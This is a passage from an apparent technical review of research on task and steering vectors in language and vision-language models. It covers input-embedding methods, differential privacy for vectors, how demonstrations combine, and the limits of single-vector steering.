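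If "above" gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, "right" gives it 0.2 and the others give it zero, the combined vector is 0.6 v(above) + 0.4 v(right). On diagonal relations, these combined vectors scored 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt. Once the weights are known, the model no longer needs the solved example. These relations are simple, and the paper leaves physical and social ones to later work.

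### Two vectors at the input

All the methods described so far intervene inside the network. Ding and colleagues' STAVE, published in October 2026, changes only the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. An operator switches tasks by swapping one pair of vectors for another. STAVE is a borderline case of a task vector because it adds trained vectors to the residual stream only at the stream's starting point. The software therefore does not have to interrupt any layer during the run.

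The readout vector goes to the final token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector goes to most of the other tokens, including those of the picture and the question. If a vector v applies to N tokens, each of their embeddings e changes to

e + v/√N.

Dividing by √N keeps the total size of the change the same for short and long prompts. It also explains why a single vector shared by all tokens works poorly. On the flower dataset, the method can change about 105 tokens in an Idefics2 prompt, 64 of which are picture tokens. A shared vector would put 61% of its total squared length on the picture tokens and less than 2% on the readout tokens. Yet before training, the readout tokens account for 76% of the gradient, which measures how much small changes can improve the answer, and the picture tokens account for 0.002%.

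Prompt tuning, an older method, also trains vectors at the input, but inserts them as extra tokens. If the original tokens stay the same, extra tokens cannot change the relative attention a layer gives to each of them. For example, if a head gives the picture a weight of 0.6 and the question 0.4, an inserted token that takes half of the attention reduces these weights to 0.3 and 0.2, which is the same ratio. STAVE changes the existing tokens, so it can alter the ratio without lengthening the prompt.

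Ding and colleagues trained the two vectors on 1,000 labelled questions, with and without examples in the prompt. They compared STAVE with LoRA and with HiFICL, which trains additional keys and values for every layer. VQAv2 is a large set of general questions about pictures. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Trained numbers (Idefics2) | LLaVA: VQAv2 | LLaVA: OK-VQA | Idefics2: VQAv2 | Idefics2: OK-VQA |
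|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | none | 27.7 | 12.9 | 47.6 | 29.5 |
| 8 examples | none | 68.6 | 48.4 | 67.4 | 57.4 |
| LoRA | 17.6 million | 74.7 | 53.1 | 71.1 | 59.2 |
| HiFICL | 2.2 million | 75.4 | 54.5 | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| STAVE | 8,192 | 76.1 | 55.8 | 73.4 | 61.0 |

STAVE takes no longer to answer than the unaided model, while LoRA takes about 40% longer per generated token. The low scores in the first row make the vectors seem to add more than they do, because LLaVA without examples began almost every answer on VQAv2 with a piece of the prompt's template. The differences between the trained methods are small, and it is remarkable that 8,192 numbers do as well as millions. Ding and colleagues report the best result from any training pass, which probably inflates all their scores. On the image classification tests, though, HiFICL was ahead in four of six cases, by up to 1.7 points.

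The method also works for text. On Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks, STAVE averaged 91.5% across five language models, compared with 90.8% for 15 demonstrations and 75.8% for Hendel's vectors. STAVE used up to 256 labelled training queries per task.

The later the layer after which Ding and colleagues added the two vectors, the smaller the benefit. Yang and colleagues' learned task vectors also gave the highest accuracy in early layers, but recorded ones did not.

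### What a vector can reveal about its examples

A hospital or a tax adviser might want to make a task vector from pictures of clients' documents. The vector would be an average of the activations that the pictures produced, and would not contain the pictures themselves. But someone who had the average of 100 recorded activations and knew 99 of them could calculate the last one exactly. Someone who could only send queries might still try a membership inference attack, which uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular record was among the examples. Ngong and colleagues base their concern on such attacks against prompts that contain private examples, and on image-text models' ability to read names and numbers in a picture.

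They protect the vector with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what someone releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the procedure that makes the vector, and O any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in O) + δ.

With ε = 1, a single record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as probable, plus a small allowance δ of 1 in 100,000.

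Ngong and colleagues divide 900 examples into 100 groups of nine, so that each example appears in only one prompt. They record the head outputs for each group and shorten them if necessary, so that the outputs of any one layer have a combined length of at most C = 1. Then they average over the groups and add random noise to every number. For S layers and m groups, they calculate the largest effect of one example as

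Δ = √S · C / m = √32 / 100 ≈ 0.057.

The standard formula for the noise's standard deviation is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, which gives about 0.27. Their implementation uses a tighter formula that needs somewhat less noise. They add the noise once, and the guarantee then holds for any number of queries. It protects single examples, however, so a person with pictures in several groups has weaker protection.

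The value of Δ also seems too small. Two vectors of length 1 differ by 2 if they point in opposite directions, so changing one example could move the average twice as far as the formula allows. The noise would then have to be twice as large to give the stated guarantee.

Privacy reduced accuracy moderately on VizWiz. Qwen-VL scored 35% without examples, 54.6% with the ordinary vector and 50.4% with the private one at ε = 1, so the private vector kept almost four fifths of the gain. On flowers, the model scored 96.2% with the private vector and 76.8% with the ordinary one. Ngong and colleagues suggest that shortening removes extreme values and that noise can stabilise the result.

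Another possible explanation is that REINFORCE finds random outputs that happen to help. The recorded outputs of one layer have a length of at most 1, spread over 4,096 numbers. Noise of 0.27 in each number has a total length of about 0.27 × √4,096 ≈ 17, so the stored vector should be mostly noise, and REINFORCE selects heads after the noise is added. Running the same search on pure noise would show how much of the accuracy depends on the private examples.

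The search for heads also needs labelled data. If similar public examples exist, using them does not weaken privacy. Otherwise the search has to use private examples and add more noise, and accuracy usually becomes stable only at ε = 1 or above. With Idefics2, even the version that used public examples failed on two sets of medical questions, about radiology and pathology images.

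## What does the network do with the vector?

Studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly of tasks with one-word answers, trace how a model forms a task vector from the demonstrations and how later layers turn an injected vector into an answer. They are also relevant to the common assumption that if a vector makes a model perform a task, it must be the model's own representation of that task.

### How the demonstrations add up

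Todd and colleagues average each head's output over many prompts, which hides what any single demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead computed a function vector for each prompt and split it into parts. (They are not the group that analysed Astra's weight edit.) For each demonstration i, they blocked attention so that the last token could receive information only from that demonstration and the query. The summed output of the selected heads under this restriction is v(i), the demonstration's own vector. They then looked for the weights w that best satisfied

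v ≈ w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + … + w(n)v(n).

Each weight belongs to a position, so the third demonstration has the same weight in every prompt of a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means they point the same way) for prompts with three, five and ten demonstrations. Wang and colleagues ran a significance test, which ruled out that the fit was good merely because all the v(i) in a prompt come from the same task. When they injected the weighted sums into zero-shot prompts, the sums restored most of the accuracy that the real vectors gave.

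The weights differ partly because some demonstrations are clearer than others. For example, "cut → cut" could illustrate either copying or the past tense, while "sing → sang" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 61% of the heads' attention. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an even split would give.

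A model therefore recognises a clear demonstration largely by processing it together with the others. When the five demonstrations in a prompt were isolated from one another, the heads kept some of their preference for clear ones. That preference disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones. On ordinary tasks without ambiguous demonstrations, the heads mostly favoured recent ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the same preference for recent labels, along with a group of heads that counteracts it.

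The exchange between demonstrations could improve a function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the values they copy from there. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues measured the vector's accuracy F in four conditions, with attention and values each taken from a run with the exchange (1) or without it (0). The contribution of attention is its average effect over the two conditions for the values:

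contribution of attention = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)].

Suppose accuracy is 0.40 without the exchange, 0.60 with only the attention changed, 0.45 with only the values changed, and 0.70 with both. Changing the attention adds 0.20 when the values are unchanged and 0.25 when they are changed, so attention contributes the average, 0.225, of the total gain of 0.30. The values contribute the other 0.075. In the real experiments with Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, attention usually contributed more than the values. Changing the values helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

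These results also help to choose between the two kinds of in-context learning that Hendel and colleagues described. If a model answered by finding the demonstration most similar to the query, the query should determine which demonstrations receive attention. Wang and colleagues replaced the query and the demonstrations in turn. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the query altered the total attention the demonstrations received, while changing the demonstrations altered how the heads divided that attention among them. On capitalisation, however, the query had more influence on that division. The heads that form a function vector thus seem to attend mainly to evidence about the rule, at least in simple mappings between words.

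### Features that detect and execute a task

A function vector is a sum over demonstrations, but it can also be split into parts by content. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

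Applying an autoencoder directly to a task vector worked badly. In Gemma 1 2B, it returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the vector rebuilt from them was less effective. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that a task vector, as an average over many prompts, is an unusual input for an autoencoder that learned from single activations. They therefore took the autoencoder's weights θ as a starting point and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise

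loss on zero-shot prompts + λ · sum of the absolute values of θ.

The second term pushes unnecessary weights to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features and kept the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features were active just before the model had to perform the task. For example, a feature for antonyms was active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word of the pair. In prompts with demonstrations, these task-executing features had 89.8% of their total activation on the arrows. Adding one of them to a zero-shot prompt usually improved performance on a single task. Several tasks that translate into or out of English shared a general translation feature, so fully describing those tasks requires a second feature for the language.

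Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detecting features, which are active once a task has been completed. Almost all of their activation (96.8%) fell on the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". They work best at layer 11, one layer before the executing features. Removing a task's detecting features made its executing features much less active, but the link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

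The two sets of findings are consistent. Each demonstration's output carries a signal about the task, and attention heads copy these signals to the last arrow, where they add up. Kharlapenko and colleagues held the attention weights fixed while removing the detecting features, so the loss of activity came from a change in what the heads copied. The clear demonstrations in Wang and colleagues' work matter because the heads copy more from them. The explanation is incomplete, since a circuit of 500 features and token types reproduced only about 60% of Gemma's performance on average, and the search left out the first ten of the model's 18 layers.

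### How later layers read the vector

Yang and colleagues used their learned task vectors to examine which later components make use of an injected vector. A head's output at the last token N is

a = Σ c(j) · O V h(j),

where the sum runs over the tokens j, c(j) is the attention weight on token j, and h(j) is that token's hidden state. The matrix V picks out what to copy, and the matrix O writes it into the residual stream. If someone adds a task vector θ to the last token's hidden state, the head's output gains the term

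c(N) · O V θ,

apart from the effects of rescaling and of any change in the attention weights. The vector can therefore influence the answer through a head's value and output matrices, provided that the head attends to the last token.

To test whether this route is important, Yang and colleagues calculated O V θ for every head after the injection layer, added up the results and scaled the sum to the length of θ. They then injected this sum in place of θ. They also added θ after the last layer, but this addition made little difference. The sum recovered much of the original gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from the perceptrons recovered much less. The test is only approximate, because it gives every head the same weight and sends the sum through the later layers again.

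A second test supports this. Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly each head's output affected the probability of the right answer, then set the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero. Accuracy fell far more than when they zeroed a random 10%. Many of the top heads are in the layers just after the injection, and a smaller group is near the end of the model. They attend more than other heads to the last few tokens, where they can pick up the vector. Randomly chosen heads mostly attend to the first token, which *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* treats as a null position that takes up a head's attention when the head has nothing to retrieve.

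### From the vector to the answer words

Yang and colleagues next used the film reviews of SST-2 to compare vectors injected early (layer 8) and late (layer 24) in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. When they decoded the vectors directly into words, the early vector gave unrelated tokens and the late one gave words related to the task. The late vector immediately moved the hidden state towards the directions for "positive" and "negative", while the early one took several layers to do so.

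To describe what happens in between, they looked for a matrix W that predicts how an injected vector changes the final hidden state:

final state with θ − final state without θ ≈ Wθ.

A single vector is not enough to determine the matrix W, so the researchers added small amounts of noise to the trained vector θ and fitted W to the resulting changes. They then used W to calculate which vector at the injection layer should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative", and injected that vector instead of θ. For most layers, the calculated vector was about as accurate as θ. The many non-linear steps after the injection layer apparently acted on the vector almost like a single matrix.

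Any such matrix can be written as a stretch followed by a rotation. For example, suppose the answer words' direction is (0, 1). An early vector (1, 0) has no component in this direction, but rotating it by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). A late vector already at (0, 1) needs no rotation, and stretching it by a factor of 3 gives (0, 3), which raises the answer words' scores further. Yang and colleagues found strong rotation for early vectors and very little for late ones. When they applied only the rotation, early vectors that had decoded to random tokens now decoded to task words.

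This gives a reason why their trained vectors work in late layers and recorded ones often don't. Late in the model, a useful vector must already point towards the answer words, because few layers remain to turn it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) supports this with tests of contrastive vectors on 24 sets of concepts. Where the model's own output step could decode a concept from the hidden state, such as the continent a place belongs to, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by up to 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The change was typically below 0.01 for whether a number is odd or even, which the output step could hardly decode.

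For sentiment, much of the trained vector's effect seems to come from limiting the answer to two words. The reconstructed vector promotes both words, and the rest of the network uses the review to choose between them. Antonyms require more than promoting certain words, since Todd and colleagues' substitute vectors promoted the same words as the original and still failed. The near-linear result therefore may not extend to tasks where every query has a different answer.

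### Heads that work against the answer

Some heads that respond to the task don't help with it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* tested three small Pythia models on prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B". A hidden rule determines the labels. For example, if pairs that sum to more than 7 are labelled A, the right label for "6,3" is A. One family of rules uses comparisons like this, and the other depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

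Each candidate head received a role according to its effect on

R = log P(correct label) − log P(other label).

A supporting head raises R, and a suppressing head lowers it. Heads were assigned these roles using one set of prompts. The next table gives the percentage accuracy on 500 other prompts after the outputs of each group of heads are set to zero.

| Model and rules | Nothing removed | Supporting heads removed | Suppressing heads removed | Both removed |
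|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | 54.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| 1B, comparison | 57.6 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 45.6 |
| 1.4B, comparison | 60.8 | 53.6 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| 410M, divisibility | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| 1B, divisibility | 54.6 | 31.2 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| 1.4B, divisibility | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

Removing the suppressing heads improved accuracy every time, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model with comparison rules, removing the supporting heads lowered R by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both left R almost unchanged, so someone who tested only the whole group would have concluded that these heads don't matter.

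The models were poor at these tasks even before any heads were removed, given that they had only two labels to choose from. The accuracy results also depend on the method of removal. With divisibility rules, replacing the supporting heads' outputs with their averages, instead of zero, raised accuracy in all three models, from 54.6% to 63.4% in the 1B model. The effects on R were more consistent and had the expected sign with both methods.

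A head's role can also change with the task. In the smallest model, the group of heads that suppressed correct labels under comparison rules supported correct answers for antonyms but suppressed them for capitals of countries. Earlier research on other tasks found heads that lower a word's probability when previous components predict it too strongly, which makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall. A suppressing head may therefore be useful in general even if it hurts performance on a particular task.

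This matters when choosing the heads for a function vector. In the comparison tasks, ranking heads by the size of their effect and ignoring its sign recovered 9 of the 14 suppressing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting ones. Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect keeps the sign, which should exclude heads that usually suppress the answer. But it averages over tasks, so a head that helps on most tasks could still enter the function vector for a task where it hurts performance.

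### Is the direction the task?

The evidence so far suggests that a task is a direction in activation space, and that injecting a vector shifts the model's activations in that direction. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes as the usual justification for steering. The hypothesis holds that each concept has a direction, and that the directions of logically independent concepts don't interfere. The same paper gives a reason to doubt this. Three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so changing one of them also changes another.

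Hewitt argues against relying on the hypothesis and tests two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. One is that a larger amount of a direction means a more intense version of the same concept, and the other is that adding two directions combines their concepts.

The vector with four tasks contradicts the claim about intensity. Hewitt trained it by gradient descent on ordinary language models, with an objective that rewards the desired replies and penalises unnecessary changes to the model's output. At one scale the vector steers the model toward one task alone, for example writing with negative sentiment, and at another scale toward a different task. If someone stored this vector without the scale, nobody could tell which task it specified.

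Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the network toward a different task, but whose sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. Todd and colleagues, by contrast, successfully combined vectors for "last item" and "capital" to get the capital of the last item. Hewitt's result doesn't invalidate theirs, but it means that the effect of a sum can't always be predicted from what each vector does alone.

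Hewitt's vectors may point in directions that the model never uses when it processes ordinary text, because gradient descent adjusted thousands of numbers specifically to make behaviour change with scale. Recorded averages at least come from activations that the model itself produced.

Hewitt sees no reason to consider recorded averages more natural than trained vectors. An average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also strange, and the model may never produce it for any text. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better and damage the text's quality less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

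The objection does limit what the experiments establish, which is that some directions have very different effects at different scales. Hewitt agrees that others may behave linearly. But there is evidence of similar problems with vectors that nobody trained for this purpose. In Wu and colleagues' tests, increasing the scale at earlier layers first strengthened the intended concept and then weakened it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably indicate a concept but suppress it when added and produce it when subtracted. A direction that detects a task well may therefore be the wrong one to inject.

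### Why near-linear travel allows non-linear effects

Yang and colleagues found that a vector travels through the network almost linearly, while Hewitt found strongly non-linear effects. Both can be right, because Yang and colleagues fitted their matrix to small variations of one vector at one scale, and a smooth non-linear function is nearly linear over a small enough range. Their result doesn't predict what would happen at five times the scale.

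The approximation breaks down at large scales, as the rescaling before each layer shows. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and the vector has length 1, at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the vector's component is about 0.10 at scale 1 and 0.20 at scale 2, so doubling the scale doubles the effect. At scale 10 the component is 0.71, and at scale 100 it is 0.995. The last tenfold increase in scale raises the component by less than half, and little of the original hidden state remains. Attention weights and perceptrons add further non-linear steps, so the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one.

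Even perfectly linear travel could produce different answers at different scales, because the model finally has to choose between words. In this invented example, the vector changes each word's score by a fixed amount per unit of scale:

| Word | Change per unit | Score at scale 0 | Score at scale 1 | Score at scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | +2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | +3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

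The highest-scoring word is A at scale 0, B at scale 1 and C at scale 3, even though each word's score changes linearly with the scale.

Adding two vectors can give an unexpected result in the same way, even when their effects on the scores simply add. Suppose three words start with equal scores. One vector changes the scores by +3, −3 and +2, so the first word scores highest. Another changes them by −3, +3 and +2, so the second word does. Together they change the scores by 0, 0 and +4, so the third word scores highest. Hewitt's results with summed vectors are therefore evidence against the idea that adding vectors combines their meanings, but they do not by themselves show that the network processed the vectors non-linearly.

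This arithmetic probably explains only part of Hewitt's results. If the vector passed through the later layers strictly linearly, it would change each word's score by the same amount in every context. That would make it very hard to steer whole replies for one task at a time, so the later layers most likely process the vector differently at different scales.

### Why behaviour does not single out one vector

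Suppose a vector works at exactly one scale and for exactly one task. It could still be one of many that do the same thing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no test of a model's outputs can pick out the true one. Their argument starts from the linear approximation for small changes. If someone adds αv to a hidden state, the scores of the possible next words change by about

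αJv,

where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of every score to every entry of the hidden state. Now suppose there is a vector u with Ju = 0, which means that adding u changes no score. Then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv,

so v and v + u have the same effect. Any multiple of u would do as well, which gives infinitely many vectors with different directions and equal effects. For instance, if the scores depend only on the first of two entries, then (2, 0), (2, 5) and (2, −70) are indistinguishable.

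The algebra is correct, but applying it to language models requires more than Venkatesh and Kurapath prove. J is different for every prompt. For v and v + u to have the same effect on all prompts, u must have no effect on any of them, but the proof only finds a u for a given J. A vocabulary also has many more words than a hidden state has entries, so every direction could in principle have an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that J's effective rank is low, meaning that most directions have very little effect.

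They estimate this from hidden states on 200 prompts, which varied noticeably in only about 60 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 hidden states cannot vary in more than 200 dimensions. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the dimensions in which hidden states vary are the ones in which changes affect the output.

In their main experiments, Venkatesh and Kurapath used contrastive vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added a random direction at right angles to each vector and had classifiers rate the replies to 100 prompts. They measured the difference in ratings with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In another test, with 50 random directions per trait, the means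 ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

This shows that the vectors contain much that is irrelevant to the trait, but the outputs still differ. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the scores of all possible next words. In Llama, adding a random vector of the same length as v changed these scores 54 to 84% as much as adding v did, and in Qwen, 85 to 105% as much. These are large changes in the model's predictions, but a classifier for formality or politeness would not detect them.

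Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these changes were 27 to 53% smaller than those from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Most of this difference is expected from geometry alone. A random vector is nearly at right angles to v, so replacing v with it moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding it to v. If all directions had equal effects, adding the random vector would cause about 0.71 times as much change as replacing v with it. In Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

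Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the contrastive vectors with the principal direction of the activations for the same prompts. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, yet Cohen's d between their ratings never exceeded 0.26. This is striking only if both vectors in a pair strongly affect the trait, because two vectors that hardly affect it would also get similar ratings. On a test with different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but the vectors may also really differ.

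The weaker conclusion that successful steering does not prove a vector is the model's own representation is well supported. For example, on a task with right answers, Yang and colleagues' reconstructed vectors matched the trained ones in accuracy but came from a different calculation. Yang and colleagues also trained a vector five times for each of seven tasks and got similar directions each time. This is weak evidence for a single true vector, because repeating one method would be expected to give similar results anyway. Gradient descent doesn't move along directions that don't affect the loss, so it keeps returning to the same part of a possibly large set of equivalent vectors.

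In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B encode those concepts. If they do, a sparse autoencoder should find the matching feature in each vector. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, for four steering methods at five layers. The autoencoder may be part of the problem, because Kharlapenko and colleagues also got mostly irrelevant features from task vectors that worked, until they adjusted the decomposition. Applying their adjustment to Shukla's vectors would show how much of the mismatch remains.

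## Which tasks and inputs does a single vector fail on?

Wang and colleagues found that the contributions of separate demonstrations approximately add up to the function vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, where they conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration blended from all the original ones. If they are right, the vector gives a model about as much information as one example would, which is not enough to specify every task.

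### The rank-one limit

Dong and colleagues derive the limit for a simplified transformer that learns linear maps from examples. Each input x and output y is a vector. The inputs are the columns of a matrix X, and the outputs are the columns of Y. With one layer and the best possible weights, the model's answer to a query q is W′q, where W′ is proportional to

YXᵀ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ.

Each demonstration adds one term. The product xᵢᵀq measures how similar the query is to input i, so the answer is a mixture of the demonstrated outputs, weighted by similarity.

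A task vector blends the demonstrations first, with a list of weights β. The result is one blended input, Xβ, and one blended output, Yβ. After injection this is the only demonstration the model has, so W′ is proportional to (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ and the answer to q is proportional to

Yβ · [(Xβ)ᵀq].

The part in square brackets is a single number, so the query can change only the length and sign of the answer, which always lies on the line through Yβ. A matrix that sends every input onto one line has rank one.

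The simplest task such a matrix cannot perform is a swap in two dimensions, which should map (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). The table shows the outputs the model would give, omitting the constant of proportionality.

| What the model receives | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both demonstrations | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| An equal blend of the two | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| Only the first demonstration | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

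The model makes the swap exactly when given both demonstrations, but with the equal blend it gives both queries the same answer, halfway between the two correct ones. Other weights don't help, because the correct answers lie on two different axes and the outputs of a rank-one map all lie on one line.

A rank-one matrix W can turn x into y and y back into x only if it copies x (y = x) or reverses its sign (y = −x). Both vectors must lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Then Wx = cx and Wy = c²x, which equals x only if c is 1 or −1.

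### Swaps in a real language model

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on what they call bijection tasks, which mix a familiar task with its reverse. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the model has to switch the case of each letter. The next table shows the accuracy of Llama 7B with ten demonstrations and with Hendel's task vector.

| Task | Forward: demonstrations | Forward: vector | Reverse: demonstrations | Reverse: vector | Mixed: demonstrations | Mixed: vector |
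|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The vector works well for either direction alone but badly when the query determines the direction. On the mixed letter task, the model could find the right letter but not the right case. The vector did much better on copying letters (0.98) and on antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations). Dong and colleagues identify these two tasks with the two exceptions, c = 1 and c = −1. The letter task is the clearest evidence, because on the others the demonstrations also lose accuracy when the directions are mixed.

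However, the mathematics can't apply literally to Llama. A rank-one map could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, or even copy 26 different letters, because all its outputs lie on one line. Yet the vector scored 0.91 and 0.98 on these tasks. The proof about swaps concerns one pair of vectors at a time. Llama learned the alphabet in training, so the vector probably only selects a rule that the model can already apply. If so, a recorded vector can select one direction of a relation but cannot make the model choose the direction for each query. Antonyms are easier because the rule is the same in both directions.

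The failures could also have a simpler cause, the choice of dummy query. If the dummy query in Hendel's method is a capital letter, the model is about to produce a lowercase one, and the recorded state may specify "lowercase" rather than "change the case". Such a vector would be right on about half of the mixed queries. Comparing vectors recorded after capital and lowercase dummy queries would test this.

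### What the theory assumes

The simplified transformer has no perceptrons, and its linear attention omits the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dong and colleagues train it only on randomly generated linear maps, and they restrict its weights so that it processes inputs, outputs and positions separately. They later drop the assumption that inputs and outputs occupy separate parts of the hidden state. The main theorems show that weights which form task vectors can bring the gradient of the loss to zero, so training could settle there, but they don't show that it will.

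In this model, task vectors do not improve the predictions. They become useful only if training randomly drops tokens, in which case the vectors serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. Language models are not necessarily trained this way, but Dong and colleagues suggest that other disturbances, such as normalisation, have a similar effect.

They also looked for the predicted steps in a real language model. At layer 12, just before the best layer for injection, the final arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. This supports blending but doesn't establish that the blend is linear. The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* states the conjecture more cautiously. It describes the vector as a single demonstration "distilled" from the originals and no longer calls it a linear combination.

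### Injecting several vectors

If one vector is worth one demonstration, several vectors should be worth several. Dong and colleagues therefore put a few demonstrations back into the prompt and replaced the hidden state at every arrow, using a different vector for each. A prompt with four demonstrations and a query has five arrows and needs five vectors, each recorded from its own prompt of ten demonstrations. These are the accuracies in per cent for Llama 13B on the mixed tasks:

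| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | One vector, at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add only one or two percentage points, about as much as the results vary between repetitions. On translation, they lower accuracy slightly in three of the four settings. Most of the improvement from the top of the table to the bottom comes from the demonstrations in the prompt, which a task vector is supposed to make unnecessary.

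A trained vector can hold more than a recorded one. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes single vectors, optimised by gradient descent, that made Llama 3.1 8B perform up to nine tasks on the same input without measurable loss of accuracy. The rank-one argument is about blends of demonstrations, so its limit doesn't apply to trained vectors.

### Rules and word pairs

Another remedy is to compute a different vector for each query, as Kwon and colleagues do with a matrix. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) trained a small network to do this. It takes the query's hidden state and a summary of ten demonstrations, and computes a vector to add halfway through a frozen GPT-2 model. Jhingran compared it with a fixed learned vector for each task. The table gives GPT-2 Large's percentage accuracies on word pairs that were not in the training data.

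| Task | Fixed learned vector | Query-dependent vector | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 65 | 82 | 82 |
| Past to present tense | 62 | 89 | 18 |
| Singular to plural | 45 | 41 | 67 |
| Plural to singular | 57 | 66 | 25 |
| Antonyms | 42 | 30 | 70 |

GPT-2 can evidently turn past-tense verbs into the present, but ten demonstrations rarely make it do so. The trained methods had an advantage, because they learned from many more word pairs than fit into the prompt. Jhingran's network also needed training on the task itself, and scored at most 3% on a fourth task after training on three others.

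Jhingran concludes that a stored representation can replace demonstrations of a productive rule, such as forming the past tense, but not of arbitrary pairings, such as antonyms. Training on antonyms alone, with a network twice as wide and twice as much training, raised accuracy only from 35% to 36%. The failure can't be because the model lacks the pairs, since it reached 70% on new words when given ten demonstrations. The conclusion also doesn't extend to larger models, since Dong and colleagues' recorded vector reached 73% on antonyms in Llama 7B.

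Recorded vectors scored at most 10% on every one of Jhingran's tasks. The paper links these scores to the rank-one limit, but recorded vectors in Llama 7B scored 65 to 97% on the same kinds of inflection, so the low scores must have more to do with GPT-2 or the set-up than with that limit.

### Tasks with several parts

Most tests of task vectors use only a few short tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) had language models write examples for 3,096 tasks, based on a public collection of instructions. They recorded Hendel's vector from six demonstrations and a dummy query in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Many tasks have no single right answer, so another language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for correctness and for format.

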